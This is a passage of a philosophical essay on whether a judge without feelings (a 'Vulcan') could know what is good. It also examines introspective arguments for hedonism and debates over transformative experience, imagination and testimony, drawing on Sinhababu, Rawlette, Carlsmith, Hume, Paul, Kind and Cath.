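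So Mary is not a Vulcan, even if she was born unable to feel pain. She may have felt lonely in her room and been delighted with a new textbook. Kahane thinks that unpleasant experiences needn't share one specific feel, the way red things share a look, and are related more like different colours. If he is right, Mary before her burn is like someone who has seen blue and green but not red. She can extrapolate a little, as Feigl's psychiatrist did with mania. The Vulcan is like someone who has seen only black and white. It may literally have seen every colour and heard every symphony, and so have far more varied sensory experience than Mary, but this wouldn't bring it any closer to knowing what suffering is like, so experience in general is not what a judge of suffering needs.

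Perhaps the Vulcan doesn't need to know what suffering is like to judge that it is bad. Smithies holds that you can consciously judge that something is good or bad without feeling any pleasure or displeasure. A substantively rational Vulcan might see that it is bad for people to be in states they hate because of how those states feel. Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, thinks that we can recognize the badness of pain from a detached point of view, because we cannot reasonably refuse to endorse the sufferer's own immediate judgement. This would require less of the Vulcan, which could accept that judgement without having felt anything like the pain. But if moral concepts consist partly of feelings such as guilt and anger, the Vulcan would have to borrow the concept of badness from people who have these feelings, just as Mary may have borrowed the concept of seeing red from her teachers.

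The Vulcan would have trouble judging beauty as well as suffering. Smithies discusses Moore's comparison of two worlds without any conscious beings, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He agrees that the beautiful world seems better, and says that something is beautiful if it *merits* aesthetic pleasure, whether or not anyone is there to feel it. The Vulcan can see the mountains and the sunsets. But to judge that they are beautiful, it would have to judge that they merit a response it has never had, and it isn't obvious how it could tell, except by studying what pleases other people.

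A Vulcan might be able to judge some kinds of value as well as anyone. Smithies takes from Andrew Lee the example of a world that contains a single creature whose whole experience is pain. He finds it awesome that consciousness exists there at all, but thinks the creature would be better off if it were not conscious or didn't exist. A Vulcan is conscious, so perhaps it could appreciate the value that consciousness has in itself, though without any awe. It would be in a much worse position to judge how the creature's life is going, which is what an ideal advisor has to judge.

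The Vulcan's lack of feeling would probably matter most when it had to judge how bad something is. Suppose one treatment would leave a patient with an hour of agony and another with a dull ache for a year. People who have had both kinds of pain can try to recall them, although their memories may be poor. The Vulcan can learn how intense each pain would be on any scale scientists have devised, and which treatment other patients chose. But if those patients disagreed, it would have no idea of its own why an hour near the top of the scale might be worse than a year near the bottom.

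## Can introspection show that pleasure is good?

According to some hedonists, a Vulcan lacks the only reliable evidence anyone has about what is good, as well as a sense of how bad an hour of agony is. Ethical hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), admits that most people find this counterintuitive. But he thinks that moral intuitions are poor evidence, and that a better way to discover that pleasure is good is phenomenal introspection, which means attending to our own experience to find out what it is like.

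### An argument for giving up moral beliefs

Sinhababu starts with a sceptical argument that has four premises:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about morality.
3. If many of people's beliefs about a topic are false, we should keep only those that come from reliable processes.
4. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

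These premises imply that we should give up all our moral beliefs. Sinhababu accepts the first three but rejects the fourth, because he thinks it has exactly one exception.

The first premise is true only if moral truths are objective, and Sinhababu mostly assumes that they are. On Lewis's theory of value, Ben might call durian good and a friend might call it bad without either being mistaken, because each is talking about his own dispositions. Anyone who thinks a person's good depends on their attitudes in this way can reject the first premise.

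To support the second premise, Sinhababu cites a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus and his son Telemachus kill a group of men, they make twelve servant women clear away the bodies. Telemachus then hangs the women for insolence and for sleeping with those men. The poem treats this as a minor part of a happy ending. Sinhababu adds that many societies have thought genocide permissible or obligatory. One might reply that such moral disagreements are really about facts, as when two doctors who both want to heal a patient disagree about whether a drug works, but he thinks the factual beliefs are often rationalizations of moral ones. For instance, people who already think men should have authority over women easily come to believe that women are less rational. He concedes that nobody can say exactly how much disagreement the argument requires.

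The third premise applies an ordinary kind of inference to moral beliefs. You probably believe you have an appendix because surgeons have found one in other people, though you have never seen your own. If other people's moral beliefs are full of errors, yours probably are too, unless you formed them in an unusually reliable way. Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement, so the premise may count against itself. Sinhababu thinks there is less disagreement about norms for belief than about morality. That is probably true of people in general but less obviously true of philosophers.

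Sinhababu defends most of the fourth premise by pointing out that a process that produced nearly all our moral beliefs must also have produced most of the errors. This counts against moral intuition, whether it is a rational faculty or, as he believes, an emotional response. It also counts against the method of adjusting our principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, because this only makes unreliable beliefs coherent. He regards conceptual analysis as reliable, but it shows only how moral concepts are related. It may establish that an action is better in one respect if it makes the world better, but not that anything is good to begin with. However, a process that produced only a small share of our moral beliefs could be reliable despite all the errors.

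### The brightness of lemon yellow

Sinhababu thinks introspection is such a process. If you look at a lemon and attend to your experience of its colour, you can tell that the experience is bright. He thinks that if you attend to an experience of pleasure, you can tell in the same way that it is good. When lemon yellow replaces black in your visual field, you notice more brightness, and when you suddenly feel a pain, you notice that things have got worse. Sinhababu says he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, so he eats or drinks something pleasant, considers the experience and becomes convinced again.

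Sinhababu holds that the goodness of pleasure is objective even though it exists only in minds. Your experiences of yellow are bright whatever anyone thinks of them, and someone who denied this would be wrong. On his view, someone who denies that your pleasure is good is wrong in the same way.

*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (Sinhababu 2023) defines the reliability of a process as the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Sinhababu argues that introspection is reliable about the volume of sounds, so by induction it should also be reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good. He compares this to Galileo's telescope, which people could check on distant things on Earth, giving them a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter.

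The essay concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. This seems too strong, because introspection can examine only experiences. If friendship or knowledge were good apart from how they feel, introspection would not detect it, so its failure to find other goods is not evidence that there are none. Sinhababu appeals to simplicity, noting that scientists concluded that water is H2O without testing all of it. But their test could have found another kind of water, whereas his method could never have found a good that wasn't an experience. In the 2024 paper, he says more cautiously that hedonists should doubt that other things are good rather than deny it, which is as much as the argument supports.

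### Getting the concept from the feeling

Sinhababu presents the connection between pleasure and goodness as a discovery, like the chemical composition of water. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds in *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, a summary of her 2016 book, that it is true by definition. She thinks that all positive experiences share a felt quality, that all negative ones share the opposite quality, and that being intrinsically good or bad means having one of these qualities. In her view, we get our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from feeling these qualities. Francis Hutcheson already held in the eighteenth century that pleasure gives us our first idea of good, as Sinhababu notes in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*.

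Rawlette asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist has described the colours, sounds and smells, but two qualities remain. The scientist can describe one only as "good" or "positive", and the other only as "bad" or "negative". Rawlette infers that these qualities are evaluative as well as descriptive. This doesn't obviously follow. Most of us can describe the smell of coffee only by mentioning coffee, but the smell isn't coffee. Similarly, we may need the word "good" to describe a feeling even if the feeling isn't a kind of value.

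Her definition is an obvious target for Moore's open question argument, because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure may be bad because of its consequences, or bad all things considered, so it makes sense to deny that everything pleasant is good. She thinks it makes no sense to say that unpleasant feelings are intrinsically good in every way. If someone sincerely said this, we would wonder whether they meant the same feelings as we do. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), she adds that people easily mistake the goodness or badness of things they associate with pleasure for a feature of the pleasure itself.

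This explains many cases, but Moore could still ask his question about intrinsic goodness. Suppose a torturer enjoys his work as much as someone else enjoys nursing an injured bird. Rawlette accepts that the two pleasures are equally good in themselves, but says the torturer's disposition is so harmful that it far outweighs the value of his pleasure. Many people would say that his pleasure has no value in itself. They may be wrong, but they seem to understand the question, and if Rawlette's definition is correct, they are contradicting themselves.

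### Feeling good and being good

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel, that we may know our own experiences more directly than we know anything else, and that our conviction that pleasure is good is unusually strong. But he denies that we know pleasure's value by a special route that we lack for other values. He gives different reasons depending on whether value is part of the natural world, meaning the world we can describe without saying what is good or what anyone ought to do. Experiences belong to the natural world in this sense even if dualists are right that they aren't physical.

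Non-naturalists think that goodness is a further property, beyond all the natural ones. On the usual version of this view, goodness has no effects, so it is hard to see how we could know which things have it. If it belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, we would still have the same moral beliefs. Introspection doesn't help, because it only gives us more knowledge of the natural world. To illustrate this, Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be mistaken about how it feels, but sees no reason to conclude that anyone ought to promote it. The comparison with yellow fails for the same reason. Brightness is part of how yellow looks, so we notice it when we attend to our experience. If goodness is a non-natural property, it isn't part of how pleasure feels.

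A non-naturalist could insist that introspection also gives us knowledge of non-natural properties. This is much bolder than claiming that we know what our own experiences are like, and Carlsmith thinks that hedonists have rarely defended it. He says that much of Bastian Stern's thesis, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*, consists of constructing possible defences and rebutting them.

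The claim also raises the question of why we would have this power only in the case of pleasure. Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, a physicist who doesn't want to live in an experience machine, which would give her more pleasure but cut her off from the real world. She has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in one without her consent. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway, and she comes to believe false theories and mistake simulated people for her family. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her by overriding her choice. If some mysterious faculty could let us know that pleasure is good, it is unclear why one couldn't also let Wendell know that Allan acted wrongly.

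Naturalists face no special mystery about how we could know that something is good, but we still need to know *which* natural property goodness is. Carlsmith thinks we find this out partly by working out what the word "good" refers to and partly by ordinary investigation, and that being directly aware of pleasure does neither. If Rawlette is right about what the word means, we are directly aware of goodness whenever we are aware of pleasantness. But introspection doesn't show that her definition is right, since Wendell can agree with her about how a hot bath feels and still reject the definition.

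An argument in Sinhababu's shorter essay could fill this gap. He proposes that something is good if it should please every possible being with moral feelings, and that it should please them if it makes their pleasure accurate. He thinks resemblance is the only standard of accuracy that would be the same for all these beings. A quotation is accurate if it repeats the original words, and "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car. The pleasure in hope is therefore accurate about other pleasure, while delight at the outbreak of a war misrepresents the suffering to come. If goodness and pleasure are the same thing, introspection can detect goodness.

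This argument depends on treating hope as a sort of picture. It seems at least as natural to think that hope is like fear. Fear of a tiger is accurate if the tiger is dangerous, whether or not the tiger is afraid. Even if Sinhababu is right about hope, the link between pleasure and goodness comes from his theory of accuracy, which we don't learn by introspection, so Carlsmith's main point still holds.

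### How far can introspection be trusted?

Someone who accepts that goodness is a felt quality might still doubt that we are good at detecting it. People can make mistakes about their own experiences, as when someone who expects to be burned briefly mistakes a cold touch for a hot one. Sinhababu thinks such mistakes are no worse than those we make when we see things in bad light, which don't lead us to distrust vision in general. He adds that even Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the most sceptical writers on introspection, concedes that we can tell when we are in serious pain. Sinhababu thinks most of Schwitzgebel's examples involve people reasoning about what they are likely to experience instead of attending to what they do experience.

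This makes it plausible that people know when they are in pain, but not that they can tell by introspection whether the pain is bad. Sinhababu rejects a similar step by some of his opponents, who argue that intuition must be reliable about ethics because it is reliable about mathematics and logic. He answers that success on one topic doesn't help a process that is clearly unreliable on another. Even if what people tell us is generally reliable, we shouldn't trust compulsive gamblers about the next spin of the roulette wheel. He could say that the cases differ because disagreement has exposed intuition's failures in ethics, while introspection has no such failures.

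That answer requires people who introspect on pleasure to agree that it is good. Someone who feels guilty about sex may believe that the pleasure of it is bad. Sinhababu attributes this belief to guilt rather than introspection, which is reasonable here. But suppose an ascetic with no sense of guilt attends calmly to the taste of a peach and reports that it is pleasant but not good. Some emotion may be distorting her judgement, but if our only reason for thinking so is that she disagrees, then her disagreement couldn't count against the view. Carlsmith's nihilist raises the same problem, because he attends to the feeling and describes it exactly as hedonists do, but doesn't find value in it.

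A related doubt is whether pleasures share a single quality that introspection could find. Fred Feldman thinks that pleasures have almost no feeling in common and are united by our attitude to them. The pleasure of a massage does feel very different from the pleasure of seeing a friend succeed. Sinhababu replies that looking at a lemon is also very different from looking at a clear sky, yet both experiences are bright. Pleasantness might similarly be a thin quality that normally comes mixed with others.

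Rawlette offers some scientific support for a common quality. Opiates that stop people from minding pain also relieve distress at separation in many animals, including primates. Research by Michel Cabanac and others found that people can rate very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale, and that their later choices tend to produce the highest total on it. These findings make a common quality more plausible but don't establish it. The same drug could relieve two quite different feelings, and people can rate a holiday and a bicycle on one scale by how much they want each.

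If Feldman were right, Sinhababu would fall back on a pluralist hedonism in which several kinds of pleasure each have their own kind of goodness. This would make little difference to his argument, but it would matter to an advisor comparing a life full of music with a life full of friendship. Introspection might show that both kinds of pleasure are good without showing how much of one makes up for the loss of the other.

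### Other people's pleasures

The only pleasure you can introspect is the one you are having now. Even if it is good, you still need some reason to think that other people's pleasure is good, or that your own will be next year. Sinhababu answers by using the lemon example again. If other people have experiences exactly like yours when they look at the lemon, their experiences must be bright too, because exactly similar experiences have the same intrinsic properties. In the same way, if your pleasure is good and other people feel exactly the same pleasure, theirs must be good too.

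This argument is convincing if the goodness you detect is an intrinsic property of the feeling, as brightness is. But perhaps you detect only that the feeling is good *for you*. Then the same reasoning shows that other people's pleasure is good for them, not that it makes the world better or that you have any reason to promote it. Sinhababu's theory of hope and accuracy is largely an answer to this objection.

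Rawlette gives three reasons for a more impartial conclusion:

- When she is in pain, it doesn't seem to her that the pain is a reason only for her to act. It seems that anyone who can help ought to help, other things being equal.
- The feeling itself contains no reference to any particular agent or action. We learn that pain has implications for what to do when we find out that actions can cause or prevent it, and other people's actions can do this as well as our own.
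- There is probably no deep fact that makes someone the same person throughout their life. If the links between your present self and your future self are only continuities of memory, desire and belief, it is hard to see why they should give you a reason to prevent your own future pain but not other people's.

The appeal to how pain seems will not persuade an egoist, who may find that it seems otherwise. The point about the feeling's content is awkward because a feeling that contains no reference to action also doesn't seem to include the information that anybody, even the sufferer, has a reason to end it. The argument about personal identity is the best of the three, but it assumes that your future pain gives you a reason to act now, which you couldn't learn by introspecting on your present pain.

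Utilitarians need the impartial conclusion more than an ideal advisor does. If Anna wants to know what is good for Ben, it is enough that his pleasure is good for him. She has more reason to worry about the claim that pleasure is the *only* good, since an advisor who believed it might have told Phoebe to get into the machine. Rawlette replies that we have strong hedonistic reasons to avoid such machines, because people inside them can't protect themselves if something goes wrong, but Phoebe was not objecting to that risk.

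### An advisor who feels neither pleasure nor pain

Suppose the hedonists are right about introspection, and a Vulcan has all of Anna's third-person data. The Vulcan can't learn that pleasure is good by attending to its own pleasure, because it has none.

Sinhababu's shorter essay distinguishes two ways for a process to be reliable about morality. Introspection is *independently* reliable, since it produces true moral beliefs without needing any to start with. Trusting what other people say about morality is at best *dependently* reliable, because it produces true beliefs only if what they say is true. The Vulcan therefore lacks the only independently reliable source of moral belief. But if people who introspect on their pleasure reliably discover that it is good, the Vulcan can reliably learn this from them. Similarly, most people who believe that Jupiter has moons have never looked for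 them, but their belief is reliable because somebody else did. On this view, Kahane's Mary replaces a dependently reliable belief with an independently reliable one when she burns her hand.

The Vulcan can also follow Sinhababu's reasoning for itself, since it can study the history of moral disagreement, the evolution of moral feelings and the accuracy of people's reports about brightness and volume. Once it accepts that pleasure is good, it needs no further moral testimony to judge particular lives, because on a hedonist theory how good a life is depends only on how much pleasure and displeasure it contains. In this respect, hedonism is easier for a judge without feelings to apply than a theory that lists many goods and requires good sense to weigh them.

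The Vulcan would have trouble deciding whom to trust, however. People will tell it that pleasure is good, but also that some pleasures are shameful and that loyalty matters more than happiness. It has to pick out the beliefs that come from introspection, and it can't check them by eating something pleasant, as Sinhababu can. It might learn from brain data which reports were influenced by guilt, but that wouldn't settle the dispute between Rawlette and Carlsmith's nihilist, who agree about how pleasure feels and disagree about whether the feeling is a kind of value. For that, it would have to assess their arguments, as everyone else does.

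The Vulcan might also fail to understand what it learned. Rawlette holds that if we had never had any positive or negative experiences, we might still desire some things and avoid others, but we would have no idea what intrinsic value was. Sinhababu similarly thinks that a being incapable of hope or guilt would struggle to understand goodness and rightness, much as someone who has never seen yellow struggles to understand that colour. He argues that psychopaths, who are deficient in moral feeling, can't acquire moral concepts from their own experience. He cites one who called his mother a beautiful person and almost immediately spoke of her with contempt. But someone who struggles to understand a concept may still use it correctly. A blind person can know that ripe tomatoes are red, and with the right instrument could sort them by colour. Likewise, the Vulcan could perhaps say correctly which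 of two lives was better.

How much the Vulcan would be missing depends on the earlier dispute about Mary. If intrinsic goodness is simply the felt quality of pleasure, as Rawlette believes, then not knowing what pleasure is like is the same as not knowing what goodness is like. The Vulcan would then lack a fact about value on the dualist view, but only some abilities on the ability hypothesis. Most hedonists would find the latter result odd, because it implies that introspection supplies no information about value that the Vulcan couldn't get elsewhere.

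If Carlsmith is right, the Vulcan's position is better than hedonists think, or at least no worse than ours. If goodness is a non-natural property, feeling pleasure would give people no access to it, so the Vulcan would miss no evidence by not feeling pleasure. If goodness is a natural property, the Vulcan could investigate what the word "good" refers to and which things have that property, unless understanding the word requires having felt pleasure.

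The Vulcan may also be unmoved by what it knows. Rawlette describes how Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who could not feel pain in their hands and feet because of leprosy. The sensors signalled when the patients were harming themselves, but the patients often carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients turned it off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that an effective warning has to feel bad. It seems to be evidence about motivation more than about knowledge, since the patients could understand the first signal. An advisor who merely believed that agony is bad might also be unmoved. According to Sinhababu, this wouldn't show that it lacked the belief, because he thinks moral beliefs motivate people only alongside a desire. For example, people go on eating meat while believing it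 is wrong.

Even so, the Vulcan must find out how much pleasure and displeasure each life contains. One true report that pleasure is good applies to every life, but a report of a pleasure's intensity applies only to that pleasure, and the Vulcan has no feelings of its own to compare it with.

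## Can imagination or testimony stand in for an experience one has not had?

Unlike a Vulcan, a human advisor who reads that an unfamiliar pleasure is intense can compare it with pleasures of her own, and may even be able to work out from them what the unfamiliar one is like. Broad doubted that anyone could do this for a single colour, because he thought reflecting on other shades would never give a person the concept of sky-blue. But almost two centuries earlier, David Hume had described a case in which it seems possible.

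### The missing shade of blue

Hume's *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are our sensations, passions and emotions as we first have them, and ideas are the fainter images of them that we use in thinking. Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. He then described a man who knows every colour well except one shade of blue. If the man sees all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than they do elsewhere. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from his imagination.

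The man would then have a simple idea without the matching impression, but Hume dismissed the case as too unusual to count against his rule. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* disagrees and suggests that Hume's empiricism may rest on a mistake. Most new ideas don't raise this difficulty, because the rule lets us build complex ideas from simple ones. Hume's later *Enquiry*, reproduced on the website Luminarium, gives the example of a virtuous horse. We know virtue from our own feelings and we know what horses look like, so we can combine the two.

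Amy Kind's *What Imagination Teaches* uses the term "imaginative scaffolding" for reaching a new experience by adding to, subtracting from and modifying old ones. One can divide the process into four steps:

1. Recall experiences you have had that resemble the new one.
2. Separate their parts, or the respects in which they differ.
3. Vary one of these, or join parts taken from different experiences.
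4. Check the result against whatever else you know about the new experience.

Suppose that shades of blue run from 0, the deepest, to 40, the lightest, in steps that look equal, and that you have seen shades 10 and 30 but not 20. The two you know differ only in lightness, so you can picture a shade halfway between them. If the step from 10 to your imagined shade looks bigger than the step from there to 30, your shade is too light and you can darken it. Conee's Martha could do this with cherry red whenever she liked. You could also try to imagine shade 40, which is lighter than both, but you would have no known shade on the far side to check it against.

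Mary can't get from black and white to red in this way. Each colour can be described by three numbers, for its lightness, its redness (negative for green) and its yellowness (negative for blue). In her room Mary has seen a dark grey at (20, 0, 0) and a light grey at (80, 0, 0). Halfway between them is a grey at (50, 0, 0), and every other mixture or extension of the two also ends in two zeros. A red of the same lightness might be at (50, 70, 50). Mary can write these numbers down, but she has never experienced any redness, so she has none to increase to 70.

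Arithmetic on color coordinates can also produce colors that a person probably could not imagine. If somebody showed Mary a single pale pink, at (80, 10, 0), she could perhaps imagine a pink with more red in it. Changing the 10 to −10 gives a pale green, but it is very doubtful that anyone could imagine green by reversing pink. So recombination may fail even when no dimension is missing, as it certainly does when a whole dimension is.

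Kind thinks that even Mary's case may not be hopeless. She cites Paul Churchland's example of trained musicians, who can imagine a chord they have never heard from a list of its notes. Untrained listeners hear a chord as a single undifferentiated sound, and Churchland suggested that our sensations of colour might also have an internal structure that nobody has noticed yet. Kind admits that this is very speculative and that Mary may remain an exception. A further difficulty is that the musicians have already heard the individual notes. A hidden structure in red would help Mary only if some of its elements also occurred in her experience of grey.

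### Deciding whether to have a child

L. A. Paul thinks that many of us are in Mary's position when we make major decisions. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), an experience is "epistemically transformative" if a person cannot know what it is like until they have it, and "personally transformative" if it changes their point of view so much that even their core preferences may change. Becoming a parent is her main example, and others are joining the army and having major surgery. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it isn't rational to choose whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out an argument of this kind in steps, which one can simplify as follows:

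1. Some decisions may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for you.
2. You do not know beforehand what such an experience is like.
3. If you don't know what an experience is like, you can't rationally judge its subjective value, which is the value it has for you because of what it is like.
4. If you can't rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome, you can't rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.
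5. So there are decisions that you can't make rationally.

Paul's conclusion is a little narrower. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul allows that the decision to have a child can be rational. She objects to making that decision by imagining life with the child and assigning values to what one imagines.

Prospective parents do know that children are expensive, and they could find out what broken sleep is like by setting alarms to go off at random through the night. Paul replies that the distinctive part of being a parent may be so good or so bad that nothing else matters. She compares the choice to ordering from an unfamiliar menu when somebody else is paying and only the taste matters. If you have no idea how any of the dishes taste, you have no basis for choosing one.

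If Paul is right, the problem extends well beyond parenthood. Dougherty and his colleagues imagine Mary, newly out of her room, deciding whether to accept her first date. The date has some small chance of making her a parent one day, so she can't work out the expected value of going. They argue that the same problem arises for falling out of love, riding a roller-coaster and grieving for someone, and conclude that it would affect almost every decision anyone makes. The problem would be even worse for an ideal advisor, because almost any life open to another person contains an experience the advisor hasn't had.

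### Is imagination good enough?

Kind's reply to Paul begins with the question of what counts as a new kind of experience. Paul thinks that tasting your first durian is transformative, but that tasting another strawberry is not. A first pear is a less clear case if you have eaten plenty of apples, as is a first canary melon if you know honeydew and cantaloupe. Climbers say that Mount Everest changed their lives, but for a climber who has already been up Kilimanjaro, used ice axes and oxygen masks, and done dangerous, exhausting climbs, Everest is a new kind of experience only if we count kinds so finely that each strawberry is a new kind too.

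These borderline cases don't refute Paul, since there can be clear cases on both sides of an unclear border. Kind therefore turns to the clear case, parental love. People without children have usually loved their parents, friends, partners or dogs, and Kind sees no reason why a skilled imaginer couldn't start from these and build up an impression of parental love a little at a time. She leaves open whether it would have exactly the same felt quality. Simply imagining a baby strapped to your chest after a sleepless night seems to have the limitation Thomas Nagel described when he said that imagining webbing on his arms would tell him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

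Kind thinks most people give up too quickly. They spend a few minutes trying to imagine how their friends feel about a new baby and conclude that it can't be done. But we don't judge other skills by what beginners can do. Kind once saw a street performer who was five feet eight inches tall do what she would have thought impossible and fold himself into a glass box measuring 17 by 20 by 20 inches. Some people's imaginations seem equally remarkable. Nikola Tesla said that he designed and ran his machines in his head before drawing anything. Temple Grandin tested her cattle-handling equipment in imagination with different breeds and in different weather. It worked as she had predicted, although experienced handlers who had seen the plans doubted it would.

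However, Tesla and Grandin mostly imagined new arrangements of familiar things, and they could find out whether they were right. Tesla could test whether his parts fitted together. Kind also describes how her son learned a difficult table tennis serve over hundreds of attempts or more, seeing where the ball went each time. Somebody who practises imagining parental love gets no such feedback until they have a child, so checking the result, the fourth step in recombination, is the hardest step here. They could practise on other experiences by writing down what they expect a first funeral or a first night on stage to be like and comparing it with what happens. This might show that they are good at imagining in general, but not that they are right about parental love.

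Kind reports that some members of her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before becoming parents, and that all of them said they had got it pretty much right. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they were comparing the love they felt with their memory of what they had imagined, and that memory may have changed to fit the feeling.

### What other people can tell us

People often say that you can't know what war is like unless you have been in one. Yet they buy Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, which he wrote partly for young people who might have to fight and politicians who might send them. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, tries to make sense of this apparent conflict. He points out that it would be odd to deny that Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans but never been to war, has learned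 anything about what war is like.

Cath proposes that people can know the same truth about how war feels in better and worse ways. A veteran has "gold" knowledge, "silver" knowledge comes from other experiences that resemble war in relevant respects, and someone who has only read about war has "bronze" knowledge.

Cath's example of silver knowledge is a woman who has never been to war but has worked for years as an ambulance officer, dealing with badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people. Veterans tell her which parts of this resemble what they went through. She can then attend to those parts as they happen, or remember them, and think that war feels like *this*. Cath borrows the idea from Kendall Walton, who describes a woman called Emily imagining a friend exploring a cave. Emily begins to panic, and can use her own panic as a sample of what her friend feels.

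In this example, testimony helps the officer imagine an experience she hasn't had, because she learns from the veterans' reports which of her own experiences to draw on. Mary can't use reports about red in this way, because she has no relevant experiences. The officer also needs the comparison between her experiences and the veterans' to be accurate. A veteran who had also worked on an ambulance would be best placed to make it, since most veterans have to guess what her job is like.

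Silver knowledge can be better or worse, depending on how closely the experience someone has had resembles the one they haven't. People can also know more or fewer truths about an experience. If two people have studied soldiers' guilt and shame, but only one has also studied their camaraderie and elation in combat, that person has a better idea of what war is like, even if neither has fought.

Virtual reality may be another source of silver knowledge. The abstract of Cath's talk *Virtual Reality and Knowing What It Is Like* (2025) mentions optimists who call it the "ultimate empathy machine" and pessimists who find this absurd and dangerous. A headset can let you see and hear a refugee camp, which might give you a better sample than a book would. But you know you can take the headset off, and much of what it is like to be a refugee probably comes from not being able to leave.

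Cath uses these distinctions to argue that Paul's argument equivocates. You can't have gold knowledge of being a parent without being one, but you may not need gold knowledge to judge roughly how good it would be for you. If silver knowledge is enough, a babysitter or an older sister might have it. There may be no single sense of "knowing what it is like" in which you need that knowledge to judge the value of being a parent and also lack it before having the child.

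Paul could reply that being a parent has a distinctive part that babysitting lacks, and that this part outweighs everything else. A babysitter would then have sampled the tiredness and the affection but not the part that matters most. This reply works only if such a part exists and is that important. Neither is obvious, and a childless person would struggle to find out without asking parents.

### Estimating the value without knowing the experience

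Dougherty and his colleagues reject the third step of the argument. They distinguish what an experience is like from how valuable it is for the person who has it, because two people may feel differently about the same taste. You have probably never spent a year in solitary confinement and don't know what it is like, but you know that it would be bad for you.

Their best example is the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that gives customers an experience almost none of them have had before. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of people who have been in say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would clearly be rational for her to go in.

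Reports can be helpful even when people disagree. Suppose Mary reads that half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. If she values quite liking a taste at 3 and slight nausea at −2, the expected value of trying durian is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, so it is barely worth trying if she doesn't mind the risk. She can choose these numbers without imagining durian because she has quite liked some foods and felt slightly sick after eating others.

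Dougherty and his colleagues also mention evidence from behaviour and from similar experiences. A dog that runs along a beach with bright eyes and a wagging tail is obviously enjoying itself, though we don't know what it is like to be a dog. And if Mary has hated every intensely salty, savoury food she has tried, she can expect to dislike Vegemite.

Paul finds something bizarre about choosing this way. She imagines Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one because the data indicate that it will maximize her utility. Dougherty and his colleagues reply that Anne has simply changed her mind after seeing evidence about whether having a child would satisfy her preferences. They think a decision can be "first-personal" either because you imagine the outcome from the inside or because you aim to satisfy your own desires. Anne's decision is first-personal in the second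 sense, which seems enough to make it authentically hers.

Faulkner (2022) notes in *Communicating your point of view* that philosophers have also argued against relying on testimony about morality and beauty. But a person who enters the closet is using other people's reactions to predict her own, not trusting their judgement about what deserves to be valued.

Testimony about an experience helps someone only if she is like the people giving it. *Transformative Decision* (2018) quotes Paul's warning that "experiences vary widely, so you can't rely on testimony", and says her main point is that data about large groups don't show how you in particular will respond. Dougherty and his colleagues accept that mixed evidence is hard to use but deny that the difficulty has anything to do with new experiences. They borrow a case from Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live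 jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though you know what toothpaste is like. They seem to be right, but when reports conflict, someone who can accurately imagine an experience has evidence about her own response that someone relying on the reports lacks.

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, is more optimistic about predicting individual reactions. He thinks what an experience is like for a person depends on two things we can investigate, what the experience involves (apart from how it feels) and what the person is like. "Linking principles" connect these with how the person will respond. For example, "supertasters", who have unusually many and unusually sensitive taste buds, tend to dislike strong flavours, so if you know you are one, you can expect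 to dislike Vegemite. Sharadin gives a similar example about parenthood. Depression in parents is linked to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of children with these disorders report more stress and lower well-being. So someone who is depressed has some reason to expect that having a child now would go badly, though other facts about them may support the opposite expectation.

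Sharadin points out that if the distinctive part of being a parent settles whether having a child is good or bad overall, you only need to predict whether that part will be good or bad, not how good or how bad. But that prediction isn't enough to choose between two good options. Suppose your life would be worth 60 with a child and 80 without one. Someone who knew only that both lives would be good could not tell which was better. An ideal advisor is nearly always in this situation, because she has to compare lives.

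Testimony can help you judge how good or bad a new experience would be if people rank it against experiences you have both had. If you and some parents have all been in love, and they say having a child was better, you can place parenthood above being in love on your own scale, provided you are like them. However, if most of them say it was far better than anything else in their lives, you learn that it ranks above everything you have experienced, but not by how much.

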